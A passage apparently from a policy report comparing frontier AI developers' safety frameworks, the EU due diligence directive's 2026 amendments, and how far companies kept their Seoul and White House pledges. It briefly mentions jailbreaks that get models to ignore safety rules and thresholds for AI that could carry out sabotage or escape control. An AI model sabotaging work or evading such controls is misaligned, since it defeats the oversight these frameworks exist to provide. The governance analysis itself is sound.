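French judges have been cautious about how much to demand. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its risk analysis and its procedures for assessing subcontractors, but declined to set detailed measures for the company. A more recent case, against TotalEnergies, may have gone further. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, a Milieudefensie researcher says a French court rejected the arguments, also used by Shell, that an oil company has no influence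 over the emissions from burning its products and that an order would be ineffective. Milieudefensie is not a neutral source, and a French ruling does not bind the Dutch Supreme Court.

The European Union adopted a broader law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024. In 2026, before the law applied to anyone, the EU narrowed it considerably through *Directive (EU) 2026/470*.

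| Provision | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Compensation for victims | EU-wide rules on liability | National law decides whether a company is liable |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
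| Climate transition plan | Required | No longer required |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |

Member states have until July 2028 to write the amended directive into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the amendments cut the directive's scope by 70% and cites the research group SOMO's count of 2,907 companies above the new thresholds.

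The amendments also lighten the remaining duties. A company first identifies the general areas where harm is most likely, using reasonably available information, so it normally doesn't have to question its business partners. It then examines only the most serious areas in depth. EU legislators justified the changes as a way to reduce the burden on business and improve competitiveness. Smaller suppliers benefit because they would have had to answer many of the questions, but companies can now more easily miss harm in a part of the supply chain that nobody has reported on.

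National governments have less freedom to make up for this. The EU has extended the list of core due diligence rules that member states' general requirements must match, though states can still add specific rules for particular products or risks. It has also clarified that governments may adjust existing laws to fit the directive, including which companies they cover. France could therefore use the directive to narrow its own law. Hardening can evidently be reversed, and the process can weaken a national law already in force.

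The directive would in any case do little about the misuse of AI models. It covers a company's own operations and its suppliers, but downstream it mainly covers partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products, so what customers do with a model is largely outside its scope. Legislators have addressed misuse in separate AI statutes.

### Does liability make companies publish less?

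If claimants can use a company's policies against it, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them. The companies that had been most open would face the greatest risk. Suppose a detailed safety policy would raise Marlow's chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit by one percentage point. The policy then has an expected legal cost of $2 million, which a rival avoids by publishing nothing. If many companies published less for this reason, campaigners would have fewer promises to quote and other developers would have fewer practices to learn from.

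After Vedanta, it is reasonable to worry that companies will publish less, but the ruling's effect depends on what they stop publishing. If a parent company withdraws a false claim that it supervises its subsidiaries, the public loses very little. Such a claim might also expose the company to penalties for misleading people, which is a separate legal risk. The public loses more if a careful company publishes an accurate and ambitious policy, fails to follow it once, and decides never to be so specific again.

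Saying nothing publicly also protects a company less than it might seem to. Much of the argument in Okpabi was about internal documents, which a court can order a company to disclose. The Dutch courts treated the Guiding Principles as relevant to companies in general, so Shell could not have escaped them by never endorsing them. Milieudefensie's second case relies on plans that Shell described to investors, who would not accept silence about where their money is going. A published target can even help a company in court. The appeal judges found no breach over Shell's own emissions because Shell planned to halve them. Where a statute requires publication, as in France, a company that publishes nothing breaks the law.

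In 2024, while its appeal was pending, Shell dropped its target of cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells (the emissions per unit of energy) by 45% by 2035. It also weakened its 2030 target from a 20% cut to a range of 15–20%. Shell told the court that it had dropped the 2035 target because of "uncertainty in the pace of change in the energy transition", including changes in government policy and consumer behaviour. Fear of liability may have contributed, but Shell planned to sell more gas, so it had good commercial reasons to drop the target anyway.

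Companies seem more likely to write vaguer policies than to publish none. A company under pressure from customers and investors to publish something can change "we will test" to "we aim to test", and anyone who only counts published policies will see no difference. Legislators can limit this by specifying what a policy must contain and by protecting companies that make honest predictions. US securities law already protects many company forecasts, provided the company warns investors about what could make them wrong.

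## What do frontier AI developers' safety frameworks take from outside norms?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but each writes its own and decides how firmly to word it. Some of the contents match the Seoul text, some come from laws and technical standards, and much comes from other developers.

### The parts of a framework

A typical framework covers risk areas, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and a decision rule, and specifies who decides and who may amend the text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates most of these parts.

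OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be new, meaning that the same harm would have been harder to cause with the tools available in 2021.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biological weapons if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

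Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by experts.

Safeguards are the protections a developer applies when a model reaches a threshold. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, restricting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) from theft. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

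At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision. The power to amend a framework matters as much as the power to make these decisions, because whoever can raise a threshold can change what the company has promised. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

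### Eight frameworks compared

Anthropic's safety policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework on 15 April 2025 and has since announced that it is rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists three other frameworks from 2025: Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (22 September), Meta's version 1.1 (14 July) and xAI's framework (20 August).

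The broadest comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It examines twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The table shows its findings for eight of them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Risk areas | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Tests meant to reveal full capability |
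|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
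| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Cyber, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No | No | Yes | No |

All eight also cover the security of model weights, safeguards at deployment, accountability and updates to the policy. But a "yes" shows little about how demanding a provision is. METR counts xAI as having thresholds, although xAI says it "may utilize" them. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market might not reach them. Microsoft uses qualitative levels and defends them as more flexible.

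The comparison also favours the oldest frameworks. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. METR then looked for largely the same elements in later frameworks, so the original three were almost certain to contain them all. Of the nine newer frameworks, only those of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contain every element.

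*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain, under the headings of risk assessment, mitigation and governance. Unlike METR's record of what companies have written, the paper also offers companies ideas for future frameworks.

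Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR's comparison. The policy's thresholds no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons, though a separate compliance document does. Anthropic has also added a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. OpenAI has not finished rewriting its policy but has already changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public.

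### Which outside norms do developers name?

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they write for regulators. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

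The table lists norms and other models that the two companies name. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading developers founded.

| Document | Outside norm or model | Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | SB 53 | Footnote to the introduction | Addressed "in separate compliance frameworks" |
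| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A security level defined by the research organisation RAND | Recommendations to the whole industry | "roughly in line with" |
| Anthropic, page on voluntary commitments | Seoul commitments and G7 code | Labels below descriptions of its practices | "Related commitments" |
| Anthropic, page on voluntary commitments | ISO/IEC 42001 | List of risk assessment methods | "achieved" |
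| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Anthropic's policy | Footnote to the introduction | "parallels" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Meta's framework | Footnote to the criteria for tracking a risk | "informed in part by" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Model Forum | Clause on risk assessment | "incorporates feedback from", where appropriate |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | ISO 42001 and NIST framework | Introduction | "informed by" |
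| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | METR's proposal for such policies | Introduction | "draws on" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and EU code | Introduction | "designed to meet" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | ISO 27001 and related security standards | Clause on security | "aligned with" |

OpenAI uses its firmest language for laws and information security standards. The security standards are the only ones in the table that it includes in an operative clause. These standards have an established system of audits, and business customers often ask for the certificates. OpenAI mentions the two general standards on AI risk only in its introduction and does not identify anything it does because of them.

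Anthropic's main policy does not mention the Seoul commitments. Anthropic lists them on a separate web page, last updated in July 2026, that matches its practices to several sets of pledges. For the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) also published an update on its voluntary commitments separately from its framework. Such pages help readers find the relevant practices, but they don't show that a pledge caused any of them. For example, Anthropic links its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Seoul commitments, even though the policy is older.

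A norm can also influence a framework that doesn't mention it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting, observes that proposals for managing frontier AI risk draw on both company frameworks and risk management standards, but often without explaining how the two relate. Counting citations could therefore overstate or understate what developers have borrowed.

Comparing OpenAI's two documents gives better evidence, because the company wrote the Preparedness Framework largely for itself and the Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. The Governance Framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI had removed the related category of persuasion from the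 Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The law thus led OpenAI to cover a risk it had dropped, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not yet described risk levels for it.

The law had less effect on the thresholds. The EU code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI supplied three tiers for biological weapons, but Tier 2 repeats the company's existing High threshold almost word for word and Tier 3 repeats its Critical one.

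### A weak clause and a strong one

OpenAI's Governance Framework says its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. This statement scores low on all three of Abbott and Snidal's dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. It creates almost no obligation, since OpenAI could read both texts, reject most of their advice and still claim that they had informed its approach. It is imprecise because it doesn't identify any recommendation. It delegates nothing, since no outsider helps decide whether it is true. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate delegates more, because someone outside the company had to check its management system.

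OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a much stronger clause. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified standards for adequate safeguards. The obligation is firm, with no "may" or "as appropriate", though the clause is in a column headed "guidelines". The clause is also fairly precise. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. People could still argue over "many" and "well-defended".

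The condition for resuming work is less clear. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume once the company has specified the standards, even if it has not yet met them. But the document also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI probably did not intend the literal reading.

The clause is weakest on delegation. OpenAI's employees interpret the test results, its leaders make the decision, and its board oversees it. The company can ask outside experts for advice, but none of them can declare that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI itself announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model.

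Anthropic delegates more in one situation. If it issues a risk report on a model that could automate AI research, and removes information that readers need to judge the risk, it must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer, who is asked to publish comments within 30 days. But Anthropic decides whether the model is capable enough to trigger this requirement, and the reviewer cannot stop a launch.

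While Anthropic was adding outside review, it made other parts of its policy less precise. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. In February 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need. Anthropic argues that fixed tests can miss new dangers and that fixed lists of controls are too rigid. Both concerns are reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, but outsiders can spot a missing control more easily than a weak argument.

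Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. If effective scale, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year. Someone must also judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic has revised this threshold more than once and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, when an earlier definition applied, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but reported that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached it.

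### The pledge not to develop or deploy

The signatories' firmest promise at Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The text in AGORA makes no exception based on what competitors do. The next table compares this and other Seoul promises with the two frameworks.

| Promise at Seoul | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
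|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Kept, through regular risk reports and extra analyses of much more capable models | Kept, with tests before covered launches and sometimes during development |
| Set thresholds, with government input as appropriate | Thresholds kept, but no stated role for governments in setting them | Kept, with feedback from the US government where appropriate |
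| Don't develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risks below thresholds | Softened, with required delays that depend on competitors | Largely kept, with an exception that depends on competitors |
| Assign responsibility inside the company | Kept | Kept |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Kept, with outside review required in some cases | Kept, with outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |

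Anthropic's policy used to match the pledge closely. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks acceptable. Since version 3.0 of February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

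Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

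Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have such a model, and that one rival is careful and the other careless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Under the Seoul pledge, it would have to stop if it could not bring the risk below its threshold, but its current policy allows it to continue, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. If its justification for continuing relies heavily on the risk from other developers, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

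Anthropic argues in its defence that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. This is a serious objection to a promise made by one company alone, but a weaker one when many companies make the promise together, since each signatory that keeps it removes some of the pressure on the others. However, the Seoul commitments have no enforcement mechanism, and they don't cover developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek.

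OpenAI's exception is narrower. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Some other companies adopted only half of the pledge. METR found that Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, while Nvidia had conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. Stopping deployment keeps a dangerous model away from customers but does not prevent theft of the model or harm from its use inside the company. Meta's wording is closer to the Seoul text, because Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold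 and the company cannot reduce the risk.

The Seoul text may permit such softening, because it lets signatories revise their approaches to paragraphs I to VIII, and the pledge not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV.

### A shared norm, or companies copying one another?

The frameworks are similar enough to suggest a common source. The Seoul summit may well explain why many of them exist, since only three of the twelve that METR compared predate the summit and its signatories had promised to publish frameworks. The commitments they signed also include most of the elements on METR's list, such as thresholds, security for model weights, internal accountability and a process for stopping.

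But that text cannot explain some of the closest similarities between the frameworks. It calls for thresholds for "severe risks" without naming any, yet most of the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. The G7 code of 2023 does name these dangers, so an international norm may have influenced the choice of topics. But the code does not contain the detailed thresholds, some of which are also similar. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask whether a model could help someone with a basic technical background create a weapon, and Microsoft uses a person with an education in science or engineering as an example in a similar test.

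Developers have also acknowledged borrowing from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing risks, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had aimed to offer an example others could draw on. Ruggie hoped the Global Compact would encourage this kind of learning. But copying also carries a risk, because a threshold that misses a real danger could spread to every developer.

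The two explanations are hard to separate because company practice also shaped the norms. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and the Seoul signatories later promised much the same thing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy that any developer may copy, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's survey of what companies had already written. A developer that adopts this text would be both following a public norm and copying its competitors.

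## Have AI developers done what they pledged to governments?

AI developers have done part of what they promised. On public evidence, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments carried out about half of them, and 12 of the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework for severe risks. It is harder to tell whether the companies acted because of the pledges, or whether their practice matches their documents, because they supply most of the evidence.

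### The White House commitments, point by point

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments don't specify what a company must do to keep them, so the researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each of which a company either meets or doesn't. The four indicators for the pledge on societal risks, for example, are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

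The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. They would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random at the average rate, so even yes-or-no questions required a good deal of judgment. The team often gave companies the benefit of the doubt. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

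OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was about 53% (52% in the summary Wang and colleagues published with the conference version).

Some of the highest scores are for things that companies had other reasons to do. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but that includes the points given to eight companies that had no model producing either. The other eight averaged 84%. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

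The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights from theft. This pledge had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and 11 companies met none. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 23%, but 17% is the figure that fits the individual scores.)

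Wang and colleagues gave a company zero if it disclosed nothing about how it protects its weights, so a zero doesn't show that the weights are unprotected. Only one of the eight pledges, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, because describing the defences could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies also did little model development, so the pledge barely applied to them.

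Suppose Marlow, the invented developer from earlier, meets 24 of the 30 indicators but has documented only 15, while a rival meets 15 and has documented them all. Both score 50%. Wang and colleagues defend their rule by saying that the companies made their promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without endangering themselves. This is a good reason to ask companies for more information, but a company may have kept a promise without documenting it.

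Public documents can also make a company look better than it is, and a study that excludes press reports would miss evidence of this. OpenAI received full credit for testing its models before release. But a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relayed a whistleblower's account that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o tests into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

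Vague wording makes pledges easier to meet on paper. Companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such programmes but excluded "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed developers' safety efforts, told the publication Transformer that programmes with such exclusions arguably still comply.

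### Did early signatories do better because they signed?

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring.

The first group to sign consisted of Inflection and the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Those six have the six highest scores in the study. Inflection signed on the same day but scored only 37%, below the average for the companies that signed later. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a leading developer with the staff to run tests and write reports, or belonging to a forum that publishes guidance on keeping such commitments.

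The study also scores companies at only one point in time. No comparable scores exist for early 2023, so nobody knows how many of its 25 points OpenAI would have earned before it signed. Research on the Global Compact, by contrast, could compare companies before and after they joined.

### Who published a safety framework, and when?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. METR counts 16 companies that signed in May 2024 and four that joined later. The table lists publication dates and each signatory's status in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

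| Framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Published later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published in early February 2025, just before the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft at the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published after the deadline | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
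| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. At least two of the six companies in the last row, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still published no framework by the middle of 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged them to do so.

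The signatories had also agreed on what their frameworks should contain, so publishing one did not necessarily fulfil the whole promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not delivered all the components. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published its framework on time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks by December 2023, so the Seoul commitments cannot be why those frameworks exist. Google's case is less clear, because it published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. Google might have finished the framework then to have it ready for the summit, or the governments might have based the pledge on what the leading developers already had or were about to publish. *New voluntary commitments*, a forum post reacting to the announcement, said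 that people already saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with safety plans.

The best evidence of influence comes from the other companies. Nearly nine months passed between the summit and the deadline, and six companies released a framework or a draft in roughly the last ten days. This timing is hard to explain without the deadline. But the companies may have had other reasons to write a framework. The European Union was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI at the time, and a company that expected to need a similar document for the EU might have written one anyway. In that case, the Seoul commitments would have determined when it published and perhaps little else.

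The deadline also had less effect on what companies wrote. xAI met it with a draft that set specific capability thresholds. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, reports in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that the final version, published in August 2025, no longer included them. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have removed them for an unrelated reason, and a draft is not a firm promise. But someone who read only the final version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded thresholds xAI once proposed.

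### How good are the frameworks?

SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework receives 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

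The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company exceeded 50% in any of the four areas. All of them scored 10% or less on searching for unknown kinds of danger, and none published estimates of how likely or severe its risk scenarios are. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median.

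A low score is not evidence that a company broke its pledge, because the Seoul commitments are much less demanding than SaferAI's standards. SaferAI deliberately chose standards that no developer meets, from industries that have had decades to develop them. It also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. This doesn't make G42's score wrong, and SaferAI discloses the connection and publishes its reasoning for every score. The scores describe the frameworks as of 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

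The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly. For its July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

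Anthropic received a C+ overall and a B− for safety frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C overall. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

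The next table compares the results of the three assessments. A dash means that the assessment did not cover the company.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | AI Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
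| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | – | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in every column, which is some evidence that the scores are not arbitrary, though weaker than it looks because the assessments partly rely on the same company documents. The assessments disagree about some companies. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but it also considers matters such as safety research.

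The institute's overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company kept its pledges to governments, because it covers privacy, military work and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a company can reject that call without breaking any promise.

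Trends are also hard to interpret. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added indicators and companies in the meantime, so some of the drop may not be due to greater secrecy. IBM came first with 95 points even though it never published the kind of framework it had promised at Seoul, so a high score for general openness doesn't show that a company has kept a particular pledge.

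### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said the duty to produce such reports came from the White House commitments and the G7 code. Google's spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

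Google published a short model card in April and more detailed test results over a month after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). They asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to set a timeline for publishing its safety evaluations (MLex, 2025, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*).

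Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. But it also said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing the March version, which it had earlier described as experimental.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* presents the breach as clearer than the wording of the commitments makes it. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did. They agreed to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. They also agreed to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", which doesn't clearly require Google to give the British government early access.

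Google's position is weakest on the pledge to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing risk. A journalist asked about this, and the company did not say. Calling the release experimental doesn't help Google much either, because the public could already use the model and could misuse it as easily as a finished one. Google therefore seems to have defeated the purpose of the transparency pledges for several weeks, even if one could argue that it kept to their wording.

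The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of a National Contact Point to examine the complaint. Quoting Google's pledge gave the parliamentarians a firmer basis for their complaint than a general appeal for safety, but Google could still decide for itself what the pledge meant.

### Parallel commitments in China

Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. According to METR, an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes how these mirror the Seoul commitments.

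The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai by June 2026. Only Z.ai had pledged at Seoul to publish one, so the other two had not broken that pledge. The institute's reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If they are right, the effect of the Chinese commitments would be hard to separate from that of regulation, because a company that tests its models may be doing so to satisfy a regulator.

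### What can outsiders establish?

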